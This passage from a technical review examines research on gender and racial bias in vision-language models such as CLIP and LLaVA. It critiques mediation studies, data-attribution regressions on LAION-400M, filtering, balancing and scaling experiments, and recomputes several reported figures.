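In their mediation analysis, Weng and colleagues kept the original picture as input but replaced the attention heads' activations with those from a version with the people masked. Doing this in the image encoder reduced the bias by about 53% as much as masking the picture itself. In the fusion module, activations from masked pictures lowered the bias by up to 0.260, and activations from neutralised text lowered it by up to 0.189. The image still had the larger effect there, but the gap was much smaller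 than at the input, where the reductions were 0.467 and 0.222.

The two interventions in these comparisons are unequal in strength. Masking a person removes clothes, posture and any held object along with gender, whereas replacing a word in a list of categories removes very little. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the simple text probably influenced the result. Their attempt to reduce the bias is a somewhat fairer comparison because it blurs gender in both the images and the text, although the text was still only a list. They averaged the features of each picture with those of a face of the other gender, and the features of each text with those of the same text with the gendered words swapped. The image version reduced the bias on COCO by 22% and the text version by 8%, with almost no loss in detection accuracy.

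### Language layers in LLaVA

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, reached the opposite result with generative models. They asked questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", first with the person's labelled gender and then with the other one. For one layer at a time, they replaced the activations from the changed question with a mixture of 40% original and 60% changed activations. The table gives each layer's indirect effect as a share of the total effect, on 500 FACET photographs:

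| Model | Total effect | Language layers 0, 16 and 31 | Vision layers 0, 8 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | −0.116 | 33%, 59%, 65% | 34%, 34%, 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | −0.148 | 82%, 107%, 111% | 79%, 78%, 78% |
| InstructBLIP, 7 billion | −0.121 | 11%, 39%, 50% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| InstructBLIP, 13 billion | −0.197 | 5%, 25%, 37% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language layers are the most sensitive to the replacement. They correctly explain the shares above 100% as an arithmetic result of direct and indirect effects having opposite signs.

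But the experiment could hardly have come out differently, because it changes only a word in the question, and only the parts of the model that process the question can carry the effect of that change. The language layers would show the same advantage even if the model's bias came entirely from its image encoder.

The total effect doesn't measure bias either. When a photograph shows a woman, "yes" should become less likely if the question asks about a man. A model that recognised gender perfectly and had no stereotypes would have the largest possible negative effect. Measuring a stereotype would require comparing the effect across groups, for example by checking whether "male nurse" lowers the score for a female nurse more than "female nurse" lowers it for a male one.

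The rise across the language layers does not necessarily show where the model processes gender. If the researchers had fully replaced a layer's complete output, every later layer would have received exactly what it received with the original question, and the share would have been 100% at any depth. The differences between layers therefore reflect how the model responds to a 40% mixture.

### The flat effects in the vision layers

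LLaVA's image encoder receives the photograph but not the question, so its activations are the same whether the question mentions a man or a woman. Mixing two identical sets of activations changes nothing, so the indirect effect of every vision layer should be exactly zero.

In InstructBLIP, the effect of the vision layers is zero to within 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the Q-Former, the module that connects the image encoder to the language model. The Q-Former isn't needed to explain it, because the image encoder doesn't receive the question in either InstructBLIP or LLaVA. LLaVA's results are surprising because its vision layers do have an effect. In the smaller LLaVA model, all 24 vision layers have the same effect of −0.085 on COCO, and on FACET their effects stay between −0.030 and −0.040.

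An effect that hardly depends on the layer suggests a constant offset. Something in the procedure, such as a difference in how the runs with and without replacement produce their scores, may change the result whichever layer the researcher chooses. Three other results support this:

- The last vision layer has the same effect as the others, although LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from the second-to-last layer and doesn't use the last one at all.
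- In a separate check with unbounded scores, the total effect was −0.89, but the vision layers had indirect effects of −2.51, nearly three times the total. The language layers ranged from −2.58 to −3.00, so most of their effect could be the same offset.
- When questions to InstructBLIP mentioned skin and hair but no occupation, its vision layers had effects of about −0.27, more than six times the total of −0.042. Zhao and colleagues infer that the importance of vision depends on the question, but the question still doesn't reach these layers.

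If the offset is the same everywhere, subtracting the average vision effect from the language effects corrects for it. On FACET, the share of layer 31 then falls from 65% to about 31% in the smaller LLaVA model and from 111% to about 33% in the larger one. On COCO, the corrected shares are 4% and 23%. This correction is rough, since an offset need not add to the real effect, but it removes the share above 100%. It also undermines the paper's claim that LLaVA-NeXT, a later version, relies more on its vision layers, which is based on their higher shares of 44 to 48%.

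### The models or the interventions

The difference between the interventions could alone explain why the two mediation studies disagree. Weng and colleagues removed a great deal from the pictures and very little from the text, while Zhao and colleagues changed only the text. The models may also differ, but showing that would require applying the same intervention to both studies' models.

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, applied the same intervention to two models. They trained one part at a time on celebrity portraits that contradict gender stereotypes and kept the rest frozen. They then measured how accurately the models assigned pronouns to women and men on VisoGender, the benchmark of people at work. For pictures with two people, the results were:

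| Part trained | CLIP: accuracy | CLIP: gender gap | PaliGemma 2: accuracy | PaliGemma 2: gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Text | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Vision | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Training the vision part reduced the gap more than training the text part did in CLIP, but less in PaliGemma 2, a generative model. A second way of choosing the training pictures gave the same ranking. This is the best evidence that how the bias divides between the two parts depends on the model.

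The part with the larger improvement isn't necessarily the more biased one, although Kavuri and colleagues conclude that it is. A language model can learn to compensate for a biased image encoder. It can also learn more if it is larger, and PaliGemma 2 has 2.5 billion parameters for text and 0.5 billion for vision. The researchers themselves offer this difference as an explanation. The training pictures and captions were about beards, fringes, glasses and smiles, not occupations, so some of the improvement may come from recognising gender better.

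*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the same group's September mediation study, attributes bias to the language model's expectations and adjusts attention so that the text draws more on the picture. On the paper's scale, where 1 means no bias, this adjustment raised LLaVA's score on COCO from 0.671 to 0.998, while Weng and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.435.

The LLaVA score depends on whether the model correctly names a visible person's gender. Weng and colleagues' method deliberately blurs gender, so a lower score may mean that the method worked as intended, not that debiasing the image side failed. In another model, Shikra, the method also reduced accuracy on simple questions about objects to 50%, which is no better than guessing. With the model this damaged, the result provides little evidence about where the original bias came from.

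A fairer experiment would use one model and two matched changes, such as a face edit that changes only apparent gender and a caption edit that changes only the gender word. Even then, mediation couldn't divide the bias between LLaVA's parts. A change in the photograph reaches the answer only through the image encoder, so the encoder's share would be 100% even if it encoded gender and occupation separately and only the language model linked them. To find out which part links them, a researcher would have to measure the link between gender and occupation in both the encoder's output and the answers, or connect the same encoder to different language models.

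### A large effect doesn't identify the best place to intervene

One practical reason to trace a bias is to know which part to change. Zhao and colleagues tested this on six layers of the smaller LLaVA model. They scaled down some of each layer's feed-forward weights and compared the change in a bias score with the layer's indirect effect:

| Layer | Indirect effect | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
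| Language 0 | −0.0384 | +0.043 |
| Language 16 | −0.0685 | +0.003 |
| Language 31 | −0.0755 | +0.182 |
| Vision 0 | −0.0390 | +0.183 |
| Vision 15 | −0.0404 | +0.160 |
| Vision 23 | −0.0400 | +0.161 |

They count a positive change as a reduction in bias and report a weak correlation of 0.33. The layer with the second-largest effect, language layer 16, hardly changed the score. They conclude that a large indirect effect doesn't identify a good target.

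The conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers are even less informative than they appear. The six pairs in the table give a correlation of −0.18 between the size of the effect and the change, not 0.33. With six layers, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguished from chance. The direction is also unclear, because the paper defines the bias score as the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so a higher score would mean more mistakes.

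LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use the last vision layer, layer 23. Scaling that layer's weights changed the score by exactly 0.161 at every strength, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the intervention didn't take effect. If so, the procedure itself changes the score by 0.161. Relative to that baseline, scaling language layer 16 changed the score the most (by −0.158), and scaling the other two vision layers barely changed it.

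### Female inside, male in the answer

The vision and language parts can also pull in opposite directions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four generative models on about 60 generated pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing workers whose gender wasn't visible. Asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and called 80% of the delivery drivers male. When the researchers required a guess, these were the shares of "female" answers, in per cent:

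| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 7 | 37 | 42 | 12 | 12 |
| Florist | 66 | 15 | 17 | 12 | 18 |
| Cleaner | 86 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse | 87 | 67 | 65 | 42 | 53 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 60 | 53 | 27 | 47 |
| Make-up artist | 98 | 88 | 80 | 60 | 88 |

Both Qwen models answered "female" more often for pilots than for florists, so their answers follow neither the gender makeup of the workforce nor a simple stereotype. When asked to reason first, Qwen2-VL wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but still answered "male" for a florist.

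Marin-Llobet and colleagues then used LALS, their score for comparing image patches with gendered words, to follow the patches through the layers of the language model. For firefighters and construction workers, the patch vectors leaned male from the start, and mostly leaned further male towards the end. For florists and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers, then moved back towards neutral or even male. The researchers interpret this as a filter that suppresses only female associations. No occupation combined a male association inside the model with mostly female answers.

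The earlier experiment on Qwen2-VL shows that the middle layers matter, since removing a gender direction made the answers more male. The female association in those layers had been making the answers less male, so in a mediation analysis its share of the male bias would be negative.

It is less certain whether the late layers suppress anything. The model produces its answer at the end of the text, and attention may already have copied the information it needs from the image patches several layers earlier. Later changes to the patches might then not affect the answer. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised Qwen2-VL's "female" answers from about 22% to 100%, while adding it in the late layers had no effect, as expected if the copying had already happened. However, vectors are several times longer in the late layers, so an addition of the same size changes them proportionally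 less, which could also explain the lack of effect.

To find the origin of the pattern, Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL only the names of occupations. With text alone, the female association of "nurse", "florist" and "librarian" grew towards the last layers instead of fading as it did with images. They conclude that the gender associations originate in the image encoder. But the fading happens inside the language model. The comparison is also between vectors at image patches and vectors at words, and the two may have different roles in the late layers. The results show that the language model processes the two kinds of input differently, but they don't establish that the encoder created the association.

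The evidence about the stage of training is more direct. The version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests) showed the same male default, but more weakly. Instruction tuning therefore probably strengthened the default without creating it, at least in this model.

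## Tracing associations to training images and captions

CLIP learned to match images with words from its training pairs, so if it associates women with nursing, that association should have some basis in those pairs. To test this, researchers label the people in the images, count how often each group appears with a word, measure the same association in the model, and compare the two across many words. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the original CLIP, because the company never released its 400 million pairs. Most researchers instead use LAION-400M, a public web dataset of similar size, and the OpenCLIP models trained on it. The captions in LAION-400M are alt text, the descriptions websites attach to their images.

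### A first check with pronouns

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, started with the models. They compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words that could do harm if a model tied them to one group, in categories such as occupation, crime and religion. For each word, four CLIP models picked the 100 closest faces from FairFace, which has equal numbers of faces from each gender and racial group. For two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$ among these 100 faces, the score is the entropy

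$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 for 50 women and 50 men, 0.72 for 80 and 20, and 0 if all 100 belong to one group. Gender was most uneven for occupations, while race was most uneven for religion, politics and education. In OpenCLIP, more than half of the faces closest to "homemaker" were Indian women, and "terrorist" was more than one standard deviation closer to Middle Eastern faces than to the rest.

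The model debiased for gender in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* had the strongest racial bias of the four models. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias can increase another. However, the debiased model uses 16-pixel image patches and the original CLIP they compared it with uses 32-pixel patches, so some of the difference may come from the architecture.

They then searched LAION-400M for captions that contain both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. Female pronouns made up 72% of the pronouns for "maid", 69% for "nurse", 33% for "farmer" and 26% for "CEO". These figures match the direction of the model's stereotypes, but they are weak evidence that the stereotypes came from the captions. The pronoun in a caption about a nurse may refer to the patient, and captions without a pronoun aren't counted. The search covered only seven words, all chosen because CLIP showed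 a stereotype for them, so it can't show whether CLIP is unbiased for words with balanced captions. The OpenCLIP model in the audit was also trained on a larger dataset, LAION-2B, not LAION-400M.

### Labelling 200 million people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* replaces the pronouns with labels for the people in the pictures. The researchers could still download 376 million of the pairs, and labelled them in four steps:

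1. An object detector drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
2. Three generative vision-language models labelled a sample of three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers selected 25,000 boxes per label on which the models agreed, though for "mixed" they sometimes accepted two votes out of three.
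3. They used these boxes to fine-tune a classifier based on SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, and ran it on all 199.9 million.
4. They repeated the procedure for seven racial and ethnic groups. To find enough examples of each, they first searched the captions for related countries and terms.

The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out boxes, but the three models had agreed on these boxes, so they were probably easier than average. It reached 95% and 90% on two datasets with human labels. Two people also labelled 648 images. The classifier never confused women with men in these images, but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the human label was "unclear".

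For race, chance-corrected agreement between the classifier and a human was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the two humans was 0.65. The classifier is thus about as consistent as a person, but people often disagree on this task.

Men account for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. White people account for about 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear racial label. Only 17% of the images show both women and men. Because a caption describes the whole picture, contrastive training can tie every word of it to women's appearance when the picture shows only women.

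### Crime words and negative captions

The researchers next retrieved all images whose captions contain one of 63 crime-related words. For each group, they compared its share of these images with its share of the dataset:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{share among images with crime words}}{\text{share overall}}-1$$

A group that makes up 4% of the dataset but 6% of the crime-related images has a $\Delta$ of 0.5, or +50%. These are the results:

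| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The captions counted here do not necessarily accuse these people of crimes. The word list includes "arrest", "suspect" and "prosecution", so the person in the picture may be a police officer, a lawyer or a victim. It also includes "battery" as a crime against persons, although many captions with this word presumably advertise electrical batteries.

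However, the crude count may be right for explaining CLIP. The contrastive loss rewards matching a picture with its caption regardless of the person's role in the story, so a photograph of a mourner after a terrorist attack can produce the same association in the model as a photograph of the attacker.

Caption sentiment, a second measure, shows a similar pattern. Excluding captions that a sentiment tool rated as neutral, 33% of captions for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The share was highest for images of Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

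The researchers also looked for topics typical of each group by training sparse autoencoders on descriptions of each person. Weapons and the military were among the topics most typical of Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers among those most typical of White women. This result is less direct, because a vision-language model wrote the descriptions and may have added its own associations. The topic labels can also be wrong. For example, "Java (programming language)" came out as typical of Southeast Asians, apparently because of the Indonesian island.

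### Predicting the model from the data

To connect the data with the model, the researchers used 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "client", each of which occurs at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For a word $c$, they took the images whose captions contain it and which show only women or only men. The share of these images that show women, $r(c)$, is the bias in the data. The bias in CLIP, $d(c)$, is an effect size like that of the embedding association test: the word's average similarity to photographs of women minus its average similarity to photographs of men, divided by the standard deviation over all the photographs. The researchers then fitted a straight line through all the words,

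$$d(c)=a+b\,r(c)+\varepsilon(c),\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\varepsilon(c)^2}{\sum_c\big(d(c)-\bar d\,\big)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon(c)$ is the vertical distance of a word from the line and $\bar d$ is the average of all the $d(c)$.

Suppose four words appear with women in 20, 40, 60 and 80% of cases, and CLIP's values for them are −0.5, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. The least-squares line predicts −0.42, −0.14, 0.14 and 0.42. The squared errors add up to 0.128, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.52, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.128/0.52, or about 0.75. The share of women in the data explains about 75% of the variance in CLIP's values across the four words.

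The real result depends on the photographs used to probe the model:

| Photographs of women and men | Correlation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial faces (CausalFace) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| People in everyday scenes (Phase) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Images from LAION-400M itself | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The fit is best with images from the training data, perhaps because those images show the same clothes and settings that appeared with the words in training. The pattern was similar in 12 CLIP models. The correlations were lower with words from So-B-IT, probably because that list includes many adjectives that also describe things other than people.

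The researchers also used two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to make up to 100 pictures per word, and counted how many showed women. The data explained 64% of the variance in these counts for one version and 63% for the other.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* summarises this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. $R^2$ describes how well the data predict the differences between words, not how large the bias is, so this figure doesn't mean that 60–70% of the bias comes from the data. If all four values in the example were twice as large, $R^2$ would still be 0.75, although the model would be twice as biased. For the same reason, the regression can't show whether training amplifies the bias in the data.

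### What else could produce the correlation

The data could also correlate with a model's bias without causing it, because both may reflect patterns common to many collections of web images. The Stable Diffusion models, for example, were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger dataset, yet the counts from LAION-400M predicted their bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The counts might also predict the bias of a model never trained on LAION data. Running the regression on such a model would show how much of the fit is specific to LAION-400M.

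The classifier's labels may also inflate the fit. If the classifier associates scrubs with women, it will label some hidden or ambiguous nurses as female and raise $r(c)$ for "nurse". CLIP may associate scrubs with women too, which raises $d(c)$. The two measures would then agree partly because two related models make the same mistake. Having people label the images for a sample of the words would test this.

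The counts don't include indirect co-occurrence. "Nurse" might move towards women because it often appears with "caring", which often appears with women, even in captions that don't mention nurses. The researchers leave these second-order effects to future work. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who aren't White. So the high counts of crime words appearing with Middle Eastern people are a plausible source of CLIP's association with "terrorist", but no regression supports this yet.

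Finally, LAION-400M's creators filtered the dataset with OpenAI's original CLIP model, discarding image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3. If the original CLIP matched "nurse" better with women, pairs showing female nurses were more likely to be kept. Some of the dataset's bias may therefore come from the original CLIP rather than from the web.

### Who the filter removes

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP filtering on CommonPool, a collection of web images and captions from the DataComp benchmark. They scored 12.8 million image-caption pairs, kept the 30% with the highest similarity between image and caption, and compared how often different groups passed the filter.

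To label gender, they ran Amazon's face analysis service on a sample and used the roughly 11,000 images with exactly one detected face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. These figures imply that about 29% of the images of men and 25% of the images of women passed the filter, so a difference of only four points noticeably widened the imbalance. A second method, which compared the faces with portraits of people who had stated their own gender, gave a smaller difference (27.6% for men and 24.9% for women). Girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but older women passed much less often than older men.

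Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that are already scarce. This fits their results for gender and for language, where English captions were the most common and the most likely to pass, but not their results for race. White faces made up two thirds of the sample but passed less often than Black and Latino faces, and only Asian faces had a lower pass rate.

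A filter could also strengthen associations, since captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men, and captions with "queen" passed more often if they mentioned women. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of pictures of female and male nurses, and 36% of the women's pictures pass the filter but 24% of the men's do. Women will then make up 60% of the nurses in the filtered dataset, and the next model trained on it will learn from that imbalance.

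Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" were also more likely to fail the filter than those with other identity words. Hong and colleagues caution that the filter may be reacting to differences in alt text quality between websites rather than to the groups themselves. A direct test would keep the caption, change only the apparent gender of the person in the picture, and check whether the pair still passes.

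### Retraining on balanced data

Researchers can estimate how removing a single document would change a bias in word embeddings. For CLIP, the most direct test so far is to change the dataset and retrain the model. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models this way, most of them on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's private web dataset.

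Their algorithm gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it. In the simplest case, $s$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $y$ is 1 if the pair involves a certain occupation and 0 otherwise, and the target share of women is one half. The weights should then satisfy

$$\big|\operatorname{E}[q\,(s-\tfrac12)]\big|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \big|\operatorname{E}[q\,(s-\tfrac12)\,y]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

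where E is the average over all pairs and the two $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. The condition on the left balances the numbers of women and men overall, and the one on the right balances them within the occupation. With 80 female and 20 male nurses, the sum on the right is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30. Keeping each woman's pair with a probability of 0.25 and all the men's reduces it to zero. Across the whole dataset, the researchers had to remove only about 10% of the pairs.

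In a second version, they also removed correlations between gender and proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". They reasoned that a model may link pilots with men, even if the data contain as many female pilots as male ones, because cockpits look like other machines that appear with men.

Balancing the data reduced two kinds of bias. The first, a general lean towards "man" over "woman" on random images, depended mainly on the last data the model received, so balancing the final 10% of training had a large effect. Adding proxies tended to reduce this bias further. The second, the link between gender and occupations, depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether early or late. Briefly fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data is therefore unlikely to remove its link between women and nursing. Adding proxies made the reduction in this second bias smaller, and Alabdulmohsin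 and colleagues suggest this was because the balancing algorithm couldn't meet all the extra conditions at once.

They also trained two SigLIP models on ten billion examples each, one with and one without balancing. To measure bias, they drew one picture of a woman and one of a man at random and had the model choose which showed, for instance, a nurse. The table gives the difference between how often it chose each gender, in percentage points, for the occupation with the largest difference:

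| Photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69.4% of the time, and a difference of 29.9 points means it did so 65% of the time. The reductions range from 12 to 28%. They are evidence that the training pairs cause part of the association, and stronger evidence than any correlation, because the researchers changed the data deliberately.

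The bias that remained after balancing need not come from outside the training data. The algorithm could balance only what the researchers had labelled, the same problem as in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They also used the version with proxies, which had worked less well for occupations in their smaller models. Some of the measured bias could be chance, because the largest of many differences would be above zero even in an unbiased model. The researchers conclude that balancing is "impactful but insufficient".

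Balancing the data weakened the CLIP models' associations with gender without making them significantly worse at telling women from men. It improved their classification of objects but worsened their matching of pictures with captions, because balancing mostly removes pictures of people, which are rare in object benchmarks but common in caption benchmarks. The SigLIP model, trained on pairs that had passed a quality filter, did slightly better on both tasks after balancing.

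### Retraining on less data, and on more

Developers also change their datasets for reasons unrelated to bias, and this can affect it too. One common step removes near-duplicates to save computing time. Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, trained one CLIP model on all of LAION-400M that they could still download and another on half of it, using a standard method that keeps the most unusual image from each group of near-duplicates. For a third model, they kept the image that best matched whichever of 110 descriptions of people was least represented so far. Lower numbers are better:

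| | All pairs | Half, standard | Half, FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap in recognising occupations and other roles, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| The same gap for the worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Gender skew in image search | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Race skew | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age skew | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

Standard pruning increased all three gender measures. Choosing the images differently reversed a little under half of the increase in the average gap and nearly all of the increase in search skew. It also brought the gap for the worst role slightly below its value with all pairs. For age, choosing the images differently made the search results more skewed.

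The comparison with the full dataset is not entirely fair, because all three models went through their data 16 times, so the two trained on pruned data had only about half as much training. Comparing those two with each other avoids this problem, but with only one model per dataset, small differences such as that between 0.113 and 0.109 could be due to chance. The change in who is depicted also seems small. When Slyman and colleagues tried both methods on the labelled FACET images, the share of people not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with standard pruning and to 32.3% with their method.

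More data doesn't reduce bias if the mix stays the same. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained SigLIP models on one, ten and a hundred billion different image-text pairs, with the same total amount of training. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest, so they should contain the same proportions of women, men and occupations. At every dataset size, the models matched 83 to 88% of random images better with "Male" than with "Female". In the largest model, the links between gender and occupations didn't weaken from ten to a hundred billion pairs.

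The figure of 83 to 88% exaggerates how strongly the model favors "Male". The images come from ImageNet, many of them show no people, and the model has to choose one of the two words for each image. If "Male" is even slightly closer than the other word to almost every image, the model will choose it almost every time.

Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on five billion English pairs selected by CLIP, five billion selected by their own classifier, and a random English sample of the same size. The CLIP filter gave the best results on standard benchmarks, but both filters worsened results on cultural diversity and fairness. Fairness here mainly means error rates on pictures from different income groups and world regions, so whether a CLIP filter passes on the link between women and nursing is still untested. Computing $G$ for the models trained on the CLIP-filtered pairs and on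 the random sample would test this.

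## Separating the effects of data source, training objective, architecture and size

Balancing the training pairs reduced the largest gender differences in Google's SigLIP models by 12 to 28%. Developers also choose the source and amount of their data, the training objective, and the type and size of the encoders. Released models usually differ in several of these choices, so a difference in bias between two models has many possible causes.

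### Models that differ in one factor

The simplest remedy is to compare models that differ in only one factor. Al Sahili and colleagues compared CLIP and OpenCLIP models with two encoder sizes (ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14), two amounts of data (400 million and two billion image-text pairs) and two data sources (OpenAI's private dataset and LAION). OpenAI's dataset is available only at the 400 million size, so they tested six of the eight combinations. All six models use the same contrastive loss.

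Max Skew here measures how unevenly each model gives crime-related labels to different groups. Of the two sets of photographs, FairFace shows only faces, and PATA shows people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. The table gives the change in skew when one factor changes, calculated from each model's skew. The paper's own list of changes contains errors, such as CLIP's values in rows for OpenCLIP.

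| Change | Held fixed | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large encoder | OpenAI's data | −0.96 | −0.89 | +3.47 | −2.05 |
| Small to large encoder | LAION, 400 million | +1.73 | +1.24 | +1.12 | +1.49 |
| Small to large encoder | LAION, two billion | +1.58 | −0.74 | +2.72 | +3.30 |
| 400 million to two billion pairs | LAION, small encoder | +0.62 | +0.12 | −0.34 | +0.65 |
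| 400 million to two billion pairs | LAION, large encoder | +0.47 | −1.86 | +1.26 | +2.46 |
| OpenAI's data to LAION | 400 million, small encoder | −0.74 | +0.77 | −0.17 | −2.90 |
| OpenAI's data to LAION | 400 million, large encoder | +1.95 | +2.90 | −2.52 | +0.64 |

Replacing OpenAI's data with LAION raised gender skew in three of four comparisons and lowered racial skew in three of four. According to the paper's abstract, however, LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew.

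The title, *Data Matters Most*, doesn't follow from these numbers either. The average absolute change is 1.77 for encoder size, 1.57 for data source and 0.97 for the amount of data. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested labels about warmth and assertiveness, where size and source again have nearly the same average effect (0.16 and 0.17).

Max Skew also exaggerates some of the changes because it divides by the smaller share. On FairFace, the large model's gender skew is 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION, nearly ten times as high. But the OpenAI model gives crime-related labels to 13% of all faces, and the LAION model to only 3%. With equal numbers of women and men, the LAION model's shares for the two genders must average 3%. A skew of 2.18 means one share is 3.18 times the other, so they are about 1.4% and 4.6%. The OpenAI model's shares are about 11.7% and 14.3%, so the gap is roughly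 3 percentage points in both models.

The comparisons of encoder size also vary image resolution and the number of patches. Al Sahili and colleagues gave the small encoder images of 224 by 224 pixels, which it cuts into 49 patches, and the large encoder images of 336 by 336 pixels, which it cuts into 576. The large encoder therefore receives much finer detail. Each combination also has only one model, so nobody knows how much the skew would change if the developers retrained the same model from a different random start.

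### The dispute over more data

More LAION data raised the skew in six of the eight comparisons, and Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that larger LAION datasets amplify bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* cites this result as a doubling of gender skew, but the skew doubled in only one of the four gender comparisons.

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* compared nine models and reached the opposite conclusion. For the three that share the ViT-B/16 encoder and have no extra training objective, the gender skew in image search (MaxSkew@1000) was 0.233 with 400 million training pairs, 0.259 with 15 million and 0.292 with 5.6 million. But the three datasets came from different sources (OpenAI's web data, the photo site Flickr, and a mixture of captioned images and videos, respectively), so the lower skew with more data could be due to the source.

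The training objective also affected skew among the same nine models. Adding a second objective that uses pictures without captions lowered the skew of the large model trained on Flickr from 0.255 to 0.206, almost the same as the 0.202 of the large model trained on OpenAI's much larger dataset. With the smaller encoder, skew fell from 0.259 to 0.231, but a second measure of ranking bias didn't improve.

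Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* that the effect of more training data depends on model size. They tested OpenCLIP models on 597 photographs of people with self-reported race and gender, all wearing the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, so clothing, setting and expression can't explain differences between the groups. The models chose among eight captions, such as "a photo of a criminal" and "a photo of a human being". When the training data was LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, the large model's probability of choosing "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, it fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men.

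Some of the 14 models tested are copies of the same model saved one pass through the data apart, and only three architectures have both a LAION-400M and a LAION-2B version. The result for large models comes from only one of these, ViT-L/14. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reported a similar rise for this architecture, where the average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested ViT-L/14, so the three studies are not independent confirmations.

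The probabilities also make the change look larger than it is in the embedding space. With the scaling that Birhane and colleagues used, a face's probability for "criminal" can rise from 0.22 to 0.65 when its cosine similarity to that caption rises by only 0.02 relative to the others. The only harmless caption was "human being", an unusual way to describe a portrait. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels or models could reverse the results.

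LAION-2B differs from LAION-400M in filtering as well as size. LAION-400M includes only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.30, while LAION-2B includes pairs down to 0.28. The amount of training also differs. According to their names, the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M processed 13 billion examples, or about 32 passes through the data, while most of those trained on LAION-2B processed 32 to 34 billion.

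The cleanest test of scale is by Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who used random samples of a single dataset and found that ten times as much data didn't weaken the links between gender and occupations. More data may still change which biases a model learns. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 CLIP models for the human habit of judging character from faces. The more data a model was trained on, the more the structure of its judgements resembled that of human judgements.

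### A regression over 131 models

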